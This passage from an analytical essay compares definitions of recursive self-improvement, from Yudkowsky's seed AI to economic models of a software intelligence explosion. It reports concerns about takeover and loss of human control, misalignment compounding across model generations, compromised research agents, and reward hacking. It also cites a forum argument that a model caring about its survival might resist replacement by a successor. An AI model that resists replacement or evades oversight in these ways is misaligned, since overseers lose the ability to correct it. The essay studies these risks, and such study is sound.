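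The other difference is speed. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Mint that the most important thing is that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Better iron did not speed up smiths' next improvement nearly as much.

Both replies are good reasons to take AI more seriously than compilers, but they change the definition. Someone who says AI counts because it is general and fast no longer believes that *any* feedback is enough, and has to explain how general and fast a technology must be to count.

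The defender of the broad definition could instead accept that iron and compilers count. Ball does almost this with weak recursion, which he regards as the historical norm and one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology. But then the statement "recursive self-improvement has begun" tells us almost nothing, since it has been true of AI for years, and most listeners will take it to mean much more. Thickstun says that the fear around the term rests largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence, so a company that uses the term in the broad sense may alarm or impress people who understand it in the strict sense.

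Companies and their critics both have something to gain from this ambiguity. DeepLearning.AI quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its progress alongside a lot of sincere belief. It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noted that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups focused on the trend. Ball worries that fear of strong recursion could lead governments to ban the weak kind. He supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development, but thinks that banning the use of AI to improve AI would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and make safety work harder, because AI companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and study their models. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

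### Whether the strict definition leaves out too much

Under the strict definition, a company could develop AI many times faster than before without any recursive self-improvement, as long as it still needed people to make the decisions. For example, suppose a round of research takes 90 days of writing code and running experiments, plus 10 days of decisions that only people can make. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 9 days, and the whole round takes 19 days instead of 100. Research is then more than five times as fast, even though people still make all the same decisions.

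The example also shows why some people think the strict threshold matters. Even if AI did its part instantly, the round would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could not exceed tenfold. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. AI could remove the limit only by taking over the decisions or helping people make them faster. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and it would be odd if the terms we use for AI progress didn't cover it.

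Favaro and Clark's definition excludes a future that they expect and fear. They sketch three futures for AI development, and the one they consider likely is not the one they call full recursive self-improvement. In the likely one, AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic's essay describes this as a revolution in knowledge work that could also serve authoritarian surveillance. Ball similarly concedes that weak recursion could bring faster progress in the coming year or so than anything seen so far, and could significantly raise the risks in fields such as cryptography and chemistry.

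Defenders of the strict definition can answer that other important kinds of progress can be called "acceleration." They want their term to mark the point at which people no longer direct the process, because the danger there is of a different kind. While people choose what to build, they can notice that a model behaves badly, change the plan, or stop. Favaro and Clark fear that if models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound from one generation to the next, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Ball agrees that handing over the development of AI to AI would be a bad idea, however useful it was for research.

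This seems to me the right danger to single out, but a definition based on full autonomy is a poor way to detect it, because people can lose control of a process while still having a formal part in it. An engineer who approves eight times as much code in the same working hours has an eighth of the time for each line. Favaro and Clark expect human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Automated review can catch mistakes that people miss. But if engineers began approving whatever the reviewer passed, they would be involved in every step while directing very few of them. Ball asks for human control "not just in name but in actual fact", and the strict definition does not distinguish the two.

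Other dangers need even less autonomy. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents inside companies have insider-level access to sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. This could happen even if people set all the agent's tasks.

### A model that writes most of its successor's code

A model could write most of the code for its successor while people choose the goals. Anthropic comes close to this, as Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

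The case meets the broad definition if the code helped make the successor better, which the share of code alone cannot establish. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's programming interface, which other software uses to access its models. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, but customers could have received the benefit without any new model. Sarma and colleagues note that companies do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Those figures would be more direct evidence than the share of code.

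If the code did help, Ball would call the case weak recursion. Clark's prosaic version also requires the company's productivity gains to compound, which nobody could judge from a single model and its successor.

The model does not meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, because it depends on people for its goals. Setting direction matters even if it takes only a few per cent of the hours and the AI does nearly everything else, since a research group that chooses the wrong problem can waste a year of excellent programming. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this, but reply that ideas which transform the field arrive years apart. In between, they say, progress mostly consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, at which Claude excels. If they are right, progress could still be fast with people contributing little beyond broad direction. That would be very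 important, even though it would fail the strict definition on this one point.

How much is left to people also depends on what "choosing the goals" means. Favaro and Clark compare the tasks that employees receive as they gain experience. A beginner might be asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and a senior engineer to decide what the team should build next quarter. All three tasks have a goal, but the person who assigns the first has planned nearly everything, while the person who assigns the second has left the method open. In one of Anthropic's experiments, people chose an AI safety problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. People chose the goal both there and in the export button example, but they planned much less of the work in Anthropic's experiment.

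Even Clark's picture of full autonomy starts with a person giving the AI a goal, which is to make a better version of itself. The strict definition therefore can't exclude every goal that a person chooses. It has to allow very general goals like this one and exclude specific ones, such as "make this training code run faster". Most of the instructions that researchers at AI companies now give fall between the two.

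## The view that the system must rewrite its own workings

Some people hold that recursive self-improvement requires a system to change its own workings and then use the changed workings to make the next change. On this view, an AI that chose its own goals, wrote all of its successor's code and trained the successor with no human help would not have improved itself. It would have built a better system, but its own workings would be unchanged.

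### Yudkowsky's seed AI

This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he popularized the term. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) explained how his "seed AI" would read and rewrite its own source code. He wrote the chapter in 2002 and told a mailing list that many of his opinions had changed since then (Yudkowsky, 2006), but he kept its central contrast between humans and a seed AI in his later work. Human knowledge has grown enormously because discoveries help people make more discoveries, but the brains that make them have hardly changed. A seed AI could use its programming skill to improve the parts of itself that produce that skill.

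To do this well, the AI would have to understand itself, and Yudkowsky described how that understanding might develop. At first the AI could only make its code run faster without changing the method, as some compilers do. Later it would know what a piece of code is for, and could replace its method with another that does the same job. Later still it could invent new methods and test whether they made some part of its thinking more useful. Eventually it would understand how the parts work together to produce intelligence, and could design a new part that added to that intelligence.

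Yudkowsky did not think a weak AI could get far on its own. He expected human programmers to make nearly all the important advances at first, and he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Reaching the next level would depend on whether each improvement made enough new ones possible. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines such a system as one that rewrites its code "without human intervention". In Yudkowsky's chapter, however, the AI takes over from the programmers gradually, so a system could begin rewriting itself long before it was autonomous enough to meet that definition.

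### Why he expected it to be fast

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how quickly such an AI could improve. In a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky compared asking an advanced AI for a chess program with asking it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. A chess program, however good, doesn't change how the AI itself thinks. Developing the memory method is also programming, but the AI can install the result in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

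Yudkowsky thought that recursive self-improvement had no precedent in human history. Natural selection shaped the brain, the brain produced science, and science produced bridges and computers, but neither science nor its products redesigned the brain. A seed AI would use its own intelligence to redesign that intelligence.

Yudkowsky explained the effect with a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $100 over ten years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate gains about $159. If gains do not feed back, dy/dt = m and y grows linearly. If they do, dy/dt = my and y grows exponentially, as y = y₀eᵐᵗ. Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue that the past is a poor guide to a process with a new feedback loop. He did not believe that equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI.

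The loop would also be quick. An AI that edits its own program does not have to train a separate successor, and its changes take effect after a restart at most. Each improvement would also make the AI better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. He thought the likely alternative was that it would hardly improve at all. For example, a compiler that speeds up programs can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, but running it on itself again brings no further gain. He argued that steady progress at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

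Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that returns would not diminish too fast. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet they can do far more than a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not need longer and longer to produce each advance. This is suggestive, but some of the advance came from growing a bigger brain, which is more like using a larger computer than finding a better program. He also gave no worked model to show that the middle course was as unlikely as he believed.

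Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference between Engelbart's project and a seed AI was largely how quickly a process's output becomes an input to it or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, while a seed AI would have no such fixed part. The difference is real but does not fully answer Hanson, because an AI that could edit itself would still have to find the thousands of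 small insights.

### What rewriting requires

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished software that rewrites itself from software that improves itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, which changes how they look but doesn't make them more capable. He knew of no working software that improved itself in his strong sense, in which the method of improvement also gets better.

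He also noticed a problem with the word "self". After enough rounds of improvement, hardly any of the original code would be left, so it is unclear what would have improved itself. He suggested that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement" instead. On this reading, the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, which sounds a lot like building a successor.

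Yampolskiy doubted that a system could understand itself well enough to rewrite its own workings. A squirrel cannot understand its own brain, and the difficulty of understanding a system may grow at least as fast as its intelligence. A system's complete model of itself would also fill its memory and leave no room for the results. But an improver does not need a complete model. A mechanic can fit a better fuel pump without simulating the whole engine, and the AI in Yudkowsky's example only had to understand its memory. This reply works as long as the system has separate parts that can be changed one at a time.

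### Lermen's argument about today's models

Today's models don't have such clearly separate parts. A model can read its training code and suggest changes, but what it has learned is in its weights, which have no separate section for memory. If it changed the network's layout much, the old weights would usually stop working and someone would have to train the network again. The opening post of *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* gives an admittedly unrealistic example of real self-modification, in which a model replaces some of its layers with a different type and somehow keeps all its abilities.

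In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen concludes that AI-automated AI research is a different process from the one Yudkowsky described. An AI researcher today has no special insight into its own workings. It might realise that its working memory is too small for research, but unlike a seed AI, it would not know what to edit. It would do what human researchers do, such as selecting data, adjusting settings and improving models' practice tasks, and then check whether scores went up. It might also be working on a model other than itself. Feedback would be slower because each attempt would require experiments and training.

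Lermen thinks the process could also go wrong more easily. A model might design practice tasks for a more capable successor, which then finds ways to earn the reward without doing the tasks. Like Favaro and Clark, he worries that goals could drift from one generation to the next. A system that could read its own workings would probably know how they encoded its preferences, and might find it easier to keep those preferences.

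He therefore considers a fast takeoff very likely with true self-rewriting, while with automated research he expects a substantial speed-up but finds the situation more complicated. He expects people to lose control by default in both cases.

Lermen is right that present models cannot read their own weights as a programmer reads a program. But human researchers can't read the weights either, and although this slows their research, they have still made rapid progress. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, mostly through the work of people who could not have located the model's knowledge of grammar in its weights.

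### Introspective and extrospective self-improvement

A LessWrong user called strawberry-calm draws a similar line in *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*. In introspective self-improvement, an AI observes and modifies its own thinking, with a kind of access that nobody has from outside. In extrospective self-improvement, AI systems do the research that people now do to improve AI, by reading papers, running experiments and analysing the results. The post suggests these differences:

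| | Introspective | Extrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in each cycle | Possibly shorter | Possibly longer |
| Many systems working at once | Harder to arrange | Easier to arrange |
| Gains still to be found | Perhaps many easy ones, as the method is new | Perhaps fewer, as people have looked already |
| Start | Possibly sudden | Probably gradual |
| Sharing of gains | May not carry over to other models, or even other copies | Carry over more readily |
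| Human monitoring | Fewer channels to watch | Data passes between systems where people can watch it |

The table does not show that introspective improvement would be faster overall. A system that improves its thinking in an hour gains less of a lead if every other copy has to make the same discovery for itself. Ten thousand ordinary AI researchers who share their results might overtake it. The difference in monitoring is clearer, and is a reason to distinguish the two processes even if they turn out equally fast.

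Current examples of the introspective kind are also hard to find. A model can reason about its own reasoning and decide to check its work more often, but one commenter on the post objects that the same mechanism still produces every word until someone trains the model again. Agents that edit their own harness come closer, but the weights that produce most of their reasoning stay fixed.

Training by self-play is harder to classify. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and adjusting its weights after the games. One commenter counts this as recursive self-improvement because the system learns from its own output without outside data. Someone replying in the same discussion rejects the example because the system never works out how to improve. It generates the games, and a fixed learning rule adjusts the weights. Yudkowsky's account supports the reply, since the kind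 of AI he described would also redesign the learning rule.

### Whether it matters what "self" refers to

Many organisations have dropped the narrow meaning. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* includes improvements to an AI's "own architecture, training process, or underlying code". A training process belongs to a company rather than a model, so "own" covers almost everything that goes into making the model.

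Whether an AI modifies itself or another system matters less than it seems for forecasting how fast it will improve. Imagine two identical AIs, each able to read the other's workings perfectly but not its own. If each rewrote the other every hour, they would improve about as fast as a seed AI, even though neither modified itself. A system that constantly changed its own code at random might not improve at all. Yudkowsky's scenario was fast because the AI could see what to change and try the change at once, and because the resulting system then took over the work.

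How much each cycle achieves matters as much as how long it takes. If an AI that edits itself became 1% more capable in each one-hour cycle, it would double its capability in about 70 cycles, or three days. A line of successors that improved by 1% a month would need almost six years. But a new training run can change much more than a small edit can, and if each monthly successor were 20% better, capability would double in about four months. Governments would then have very little time to respond, though more than in a takeoff within hours.

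A family of models can therefore improve even if no individual model does. Similarly, a scientist's students can learn everything she knows, go further than she did and teach students of their own, without anyone rewriting a brain. AI models could go further still, because a developer can give each new model a different network and train it in a better way, whereas human students are born with brains like their teacher's. This alters the level that Yudkowsky said human progress had never changed. Automated AI research could thus contain the feedback loop he thought was new, though it would be slower and involve less understanding.

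Extending "self" to a whole laboratory raises a different problem, because a laboratory can improve without any contribution from AI. It could, for example, train a better model by buying twice as many chips. Yampolskiy does not count a system that buys more memory as self-improving, but would count one that engineers a faster type of memory. He also doubts that people and AI working together could count as *self*-improvement if the people stayed the same. A forecaster can track a laboratory's progress without deciding whether it is self-improvement, as long as the forecast separates AI's contribution from those of money and staff.

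Identity could still affect speed through the AI's motives. The opening post of the LessWrong thread points out that a model that trains a successor risks being replaced by something with different goals. If it cared about its own survival, it might prefer to slow the race down and help people work out how to control AI first. The post claims that an AI that modified itself would face no such danger, because its memories and goals would stay the same. But this is true only because the post defines self-modification to exclude changes that alter the goals. Yampolskiy feared that small errors could build up unnoticed over many rewrites, and a definition would not prevent that in a real system.

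The success of deep learning, which produced today's models by training large networks, should make people less confident that an AI will rewrite its own code and take off within hours. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim that AI could far exceed human ability. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument point to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human skill after three days of self-play without redesigning itself. However, Go has fixed rules and cheap practice games, while AI research needs experiments that can take weeks and cost millions. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that small improvements to hardware, learning and code could together produce a mild form of superintelligence even if none of them were recursive. Someone watching only for an AI that rewrites its source code would miss this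 kind of progress.

### Whether interpretability could bring the seed AI back

Lermen expects true self-rewriting to become possible eventually, perhaps after automated researchers find network designs that are easier to understand. Existing models might also become easier to understand through interpretability research, which tries to work out what each part of a network does. An AI that was good at this research could examine millions of small circuits in its own weights and adjust them one by one. The task would suit AI well because it requires a lot of patient, repetitive work and perhaps no single brilliant idea.

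There are good reasons to doubt that editing its own weights directly would be the fastest way for an AI to improve itself. So far, AI has advanced mainly through more computing power, new research ideas and experiments, and direct edits to weights have contributed little. An AI would probably need much the same information to decide how to change a weight as training already calculates, and ordinary training might produce that information with less computation. An AI might learn to predict the effects of its edits, as some models have learned to predict how proteins fold, but nobody has shown that this would work better than training.

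If it did work, the system would probably not edit itself while running. In the AI 2027 scenario, as a commenter on the introspective–extrospective post recounts it, a model called Agent-4 studies interpretability until it understands its own thinking, then uses that introspective understanding to create a successor, Agent-5.

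## The view that the gains must sustain themselves

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" only for progress that keeps accelerating from its own feedback. Suppose an AI company stopped hiring people and buying chips, and relied on its AI systems for any further speed-up. On this view, the company has recursive self-improvement only if its research keeps getting faster, rather than slowing down as the remaining improvements become harder to find. METR attributes the view to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who reserves the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

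The economists' co-authors at METR set the term aside to avoid confusion. But they also had a practical reason to ask how strong the feedback is, because METR assesses the risks of advanced AI and needs to forecast how capable AI systems will be.

### How much of each gain comes back

Suppose that people make one improvement to an AI, worth one unit of capability, and that the better AI then produces *g* more units in the next development cycle. Those *g* units produce *g*² units in the cycle after that, and so on. The total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is at least 0 and less than 1. If *g* is 0.5, the total is two units, one from people and one from feedback. If *g* is 1, every cycle adds another unit and the total grows without limit. If *g* is above 1, each cycle adds more than the last.

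The size of *g* matters most near the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total from 1.11 units to 1.25, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

Staff at real companies keep making improvements of their own. If they supply one unit of progress in every cycle and *g* is 0.5, total progress rises from 1 unit per cycle to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. The AI has then doubled the speed of research, and someone who watched only the first few cycles would see research accelerating. But if the staff left, each cycle would bring half as much progress as the one before.

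### The growth model

In this example, every improvement is as easy to find as the last. Economists have a standard model in which ideas get harder to find, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the developer needs half as much, *A* has doubled. Let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to:

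R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect has been strong enough that steady progress required more and more research.

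Now suppose that AI takes over all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. (This assumes that software that reduces the compute needed to train models also reduces the compute needed to run them, or makes them better at research.) The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates without outside help if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research.

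The table shows what this means for three invented cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

| β | Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling compared with the last | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | About 7% shorter | 8.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
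| 0.8 | 0.75 | About 15% longer | 24 months | 48 months | 20 years |

Even with β at 0.8, software never stops improving, but each further doubling takes longer.

### A one-off speed-up and a continuing acceleration

The table leaves out the jump in research effort that would probably occur when AI systems first took over the research. If effort rises tenfold overnight and λ is 0.6, software improves about four times as fast, and its doubling time falls from 12 months to three. If β is 0.8, the doubling time starts to lengthen immediately, but software still doubles ten times in about five years, roughly a thousandfold gain, before the doubling time is back to 12 months. With β at 0.5 and no jump, progress accelerates but the same gain takes seven and a half years, so a process that is slowing down can stay ahead of an accelerating one for years.

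For the same reason, a report that a company's research has become four times as fast does not show whether the acceleration will continue. A jump of that size could occur on either side of the threshold.

Acceleration does not have to end in a mathematical singularity. If each doubling in the first case kept taking 7% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter condition than self-sustaining acceleration. *From AGI to ASI* points out that frictions in finite systems usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before then.

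Toby Ord's paper for Forethought adds an objection about timing. He shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If training a successor always took at least a month, capability would be finite on every date, though progress could still outpace any exponential, for instance if every successor improved on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last one did.

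### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Cunningham's survey of definitions quotes, that *r* could be high enough. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such systems could become much more capable just by finding better software, because each improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. This could happen much faster than a process that depended on new hardware, because nobody would have to build a chip factory or a power station first.

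Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they estimate from past software progress, as others do, that it would not have sustained itself without additional feedback. They argue that AI would supply this feedback by doing the research, and that the extra labour could grow quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far this would go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The result depends on the size of the initial speed-up, the returns to research, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Davidson's summary gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress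 more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. He describes these figures as guesses. They count only progress from software, so new chips would add to it.

*From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and better software, now grows about tenfold a year. Three years at that rate would increase it about a thousandfold.

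The 60% is not the chance that *r* exceeds 1. Thirty systems at 30 times the speed do 900 times as much thinking. If all of it counted as research effort, the growth model with λ at 0.6 would produce a thousandfold gain in about four months, even with *r* at 0.75. I take this more as a warning about the model than as a forecast, because the model has no limit on how much research can go on at once. Davidson and Houlden allow for losses from parallel work, but nobody has observed how large those losses would be at 900 times today's effort.

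### What the past record can show

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) accept that the question matters but think the evidence on both sides is poor. They estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates were all above the threshold of 1, but the ranges extended well to either side of it.

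The number of papers is also a poor measure of research input. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but counting all computer vision papers would include many that never helped language models. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

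They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the company's research spending. If research effort combines computing power and staff in proportion to spending, *r* is about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. This method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*.

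### Whether labour can replace computing power

The larger problem is that OpenAI added chips and people at the same time. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow while the stock of chips stayed fixed, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. Under a simple formula in which computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort, growth in labour alone has only a third of the effect of growth in both. Ho and Whitfill's estimates then all fall below 1, and the one based on OpenAI falls to about 0.3.

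But this formula is an assumption. If experiments were strictly necessary for progress, extra AI researchers would soon contribute nothing. If researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully, labour could achieve much more than the formula allows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by fitting two versions of a more flexible formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

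Even a tight limit can leave room for a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a version of the flexible formula in which computing power and labour are only weak substitutes. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. That would rule out endless acceleration on today's chips but still allow about 30 years of software progress, at the present pace, in one year.

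Computing power also matters if the best algorithms only work well in large training runs. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and validate. AI researchers limited to small experiments might then miss the most important discoveries, or make discoveries that a company couldn't use without more chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that would do well on a fixed number of chips, because they expected to have more every year. AI researchers working with a fixed number would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms.

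Most of the models represent more research effort as more AI researchers, but people usually imagine an intelligence explosion in which those researchers become smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Estimates of *r* may be too low if greater intelligence adds far more to research than greater numbers do, or too high if each gain in intelligence takes many gains in efficiency.

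### An estimate for the present loop

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

- **Returns to research:** how much faster growth in research effort makes software improve. This is *r* again.
- **Research response:** how much a more capable AI adds to research effort.
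- **Capability response:** how much better software adds to an AI's capability.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and find that a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. There is almost no evidence about the research response, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the gains to sustain themselves, and get about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to nearly a doubling, so the threshold is roughly where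 doubling efficiency doubles research effort, as in the growth model with *r* at 1.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the loop at a little under 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

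A loop of that strength is still important. In the growth model, 1/(1 − *g*) is also the factor by which feedback multiplies the long-run rate of improvement when outside inputs keep growing. With *g* just under 0.6, software would eventually improve more than twice as fast as it would from growth in staff and chips alone.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research, so the effect on total research effort would be smaller. For both reasons, 9% is probably too high as an average for the period.

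The 9% average could still be too low for the present. Suppose that the first 10 of the 16 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive, and the last six raised this to four times. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gains would be worth about 18% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note, METR calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

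The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of training is included. Using that figure instead of threefold, the returns to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the present loop would already meet it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

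### How long an acceleration could last

A loop that passes the threshold could fall below it again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip might now achieve half of the chip's maximum speed. AI could quickly double their speed, but further research could not raise it beyond that maximum.

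Money could help keep an acceleration going. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. In the paper's extended model, these economic loops add to the research loop, so a research loop at 0.6 would need only another 0.4 from them. This complicates the definition, because chips are an outside input if investors pay for them but part of the loop if the AI earned the money. Investors still pay for most of what AI companies spend. New chips also need buildings and electricity, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their calculation.

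### Gain, closure and delay

The economists' product does not show how much of AI's contribution gets lost inside a company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this loss in a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here *a* is the gain, or how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, which the paper calls operational closure, is the part of this gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches a successor. Frontier hardening, σ, is how much harder the next improvement becomes. When R_AI is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from cycle to cycle, and when it is below 1 they fade.

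Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain is realized, leaving 6%. If the same improvement makes the next one 8% harder to find, R_AI is 0.75. If the company then speeds up its testing and review so that 90% of the gain is realized, the increase in productivity rises to 9% and R_AI to about 1.1. Improvements become self-sustaining, although the model is no more intelligent than before. There may therefore be no particular level of capability at which self-sustaining progress begins.

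Operational closure differs from loop closure, because people can be involved at every stage and still pass on nearly all the useful work. A fully automatic process can have low operational closure if most of its results fail their tests. If everything gets through, R_AI equals the ratio λ/β from the growth model.

The delay between an improvement and the better successor it helps produce limits how fast the gains can build up, but does not affect whether the loop passes the threshold. With R_AI at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many chips and researchers the company adds. The company could raise that limit only by shortening the development cycle or strengthening the feedback.

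Extra chips and staff also speed up progress without changing R_AI, because they bring forward both the gains and the increasing difficulty. Fast progress, such as a steep rise on a benchmark, is therefore not evidence that a loop is self-sustaining, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look ordinary.

The model also applies to several companies at once. Suppose two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined R_AI is 1.1, so improvements grow across the industry even though they would fade inside either company alone. An outsider who measured only one company's internal R_AI would miss that growth.

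As research nears the limits of an approach, hardening increases and R_AI eventually falls below 1 again, unless a scientific advance opens up new room for improvement. The paper's simulations illustrate these possibilities and are not forecasts, because no one has yet measured *a*, χ or σ for a real company.

### Naam's more sceptical estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the present loop is much further from the threshold. In a 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, he writes that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

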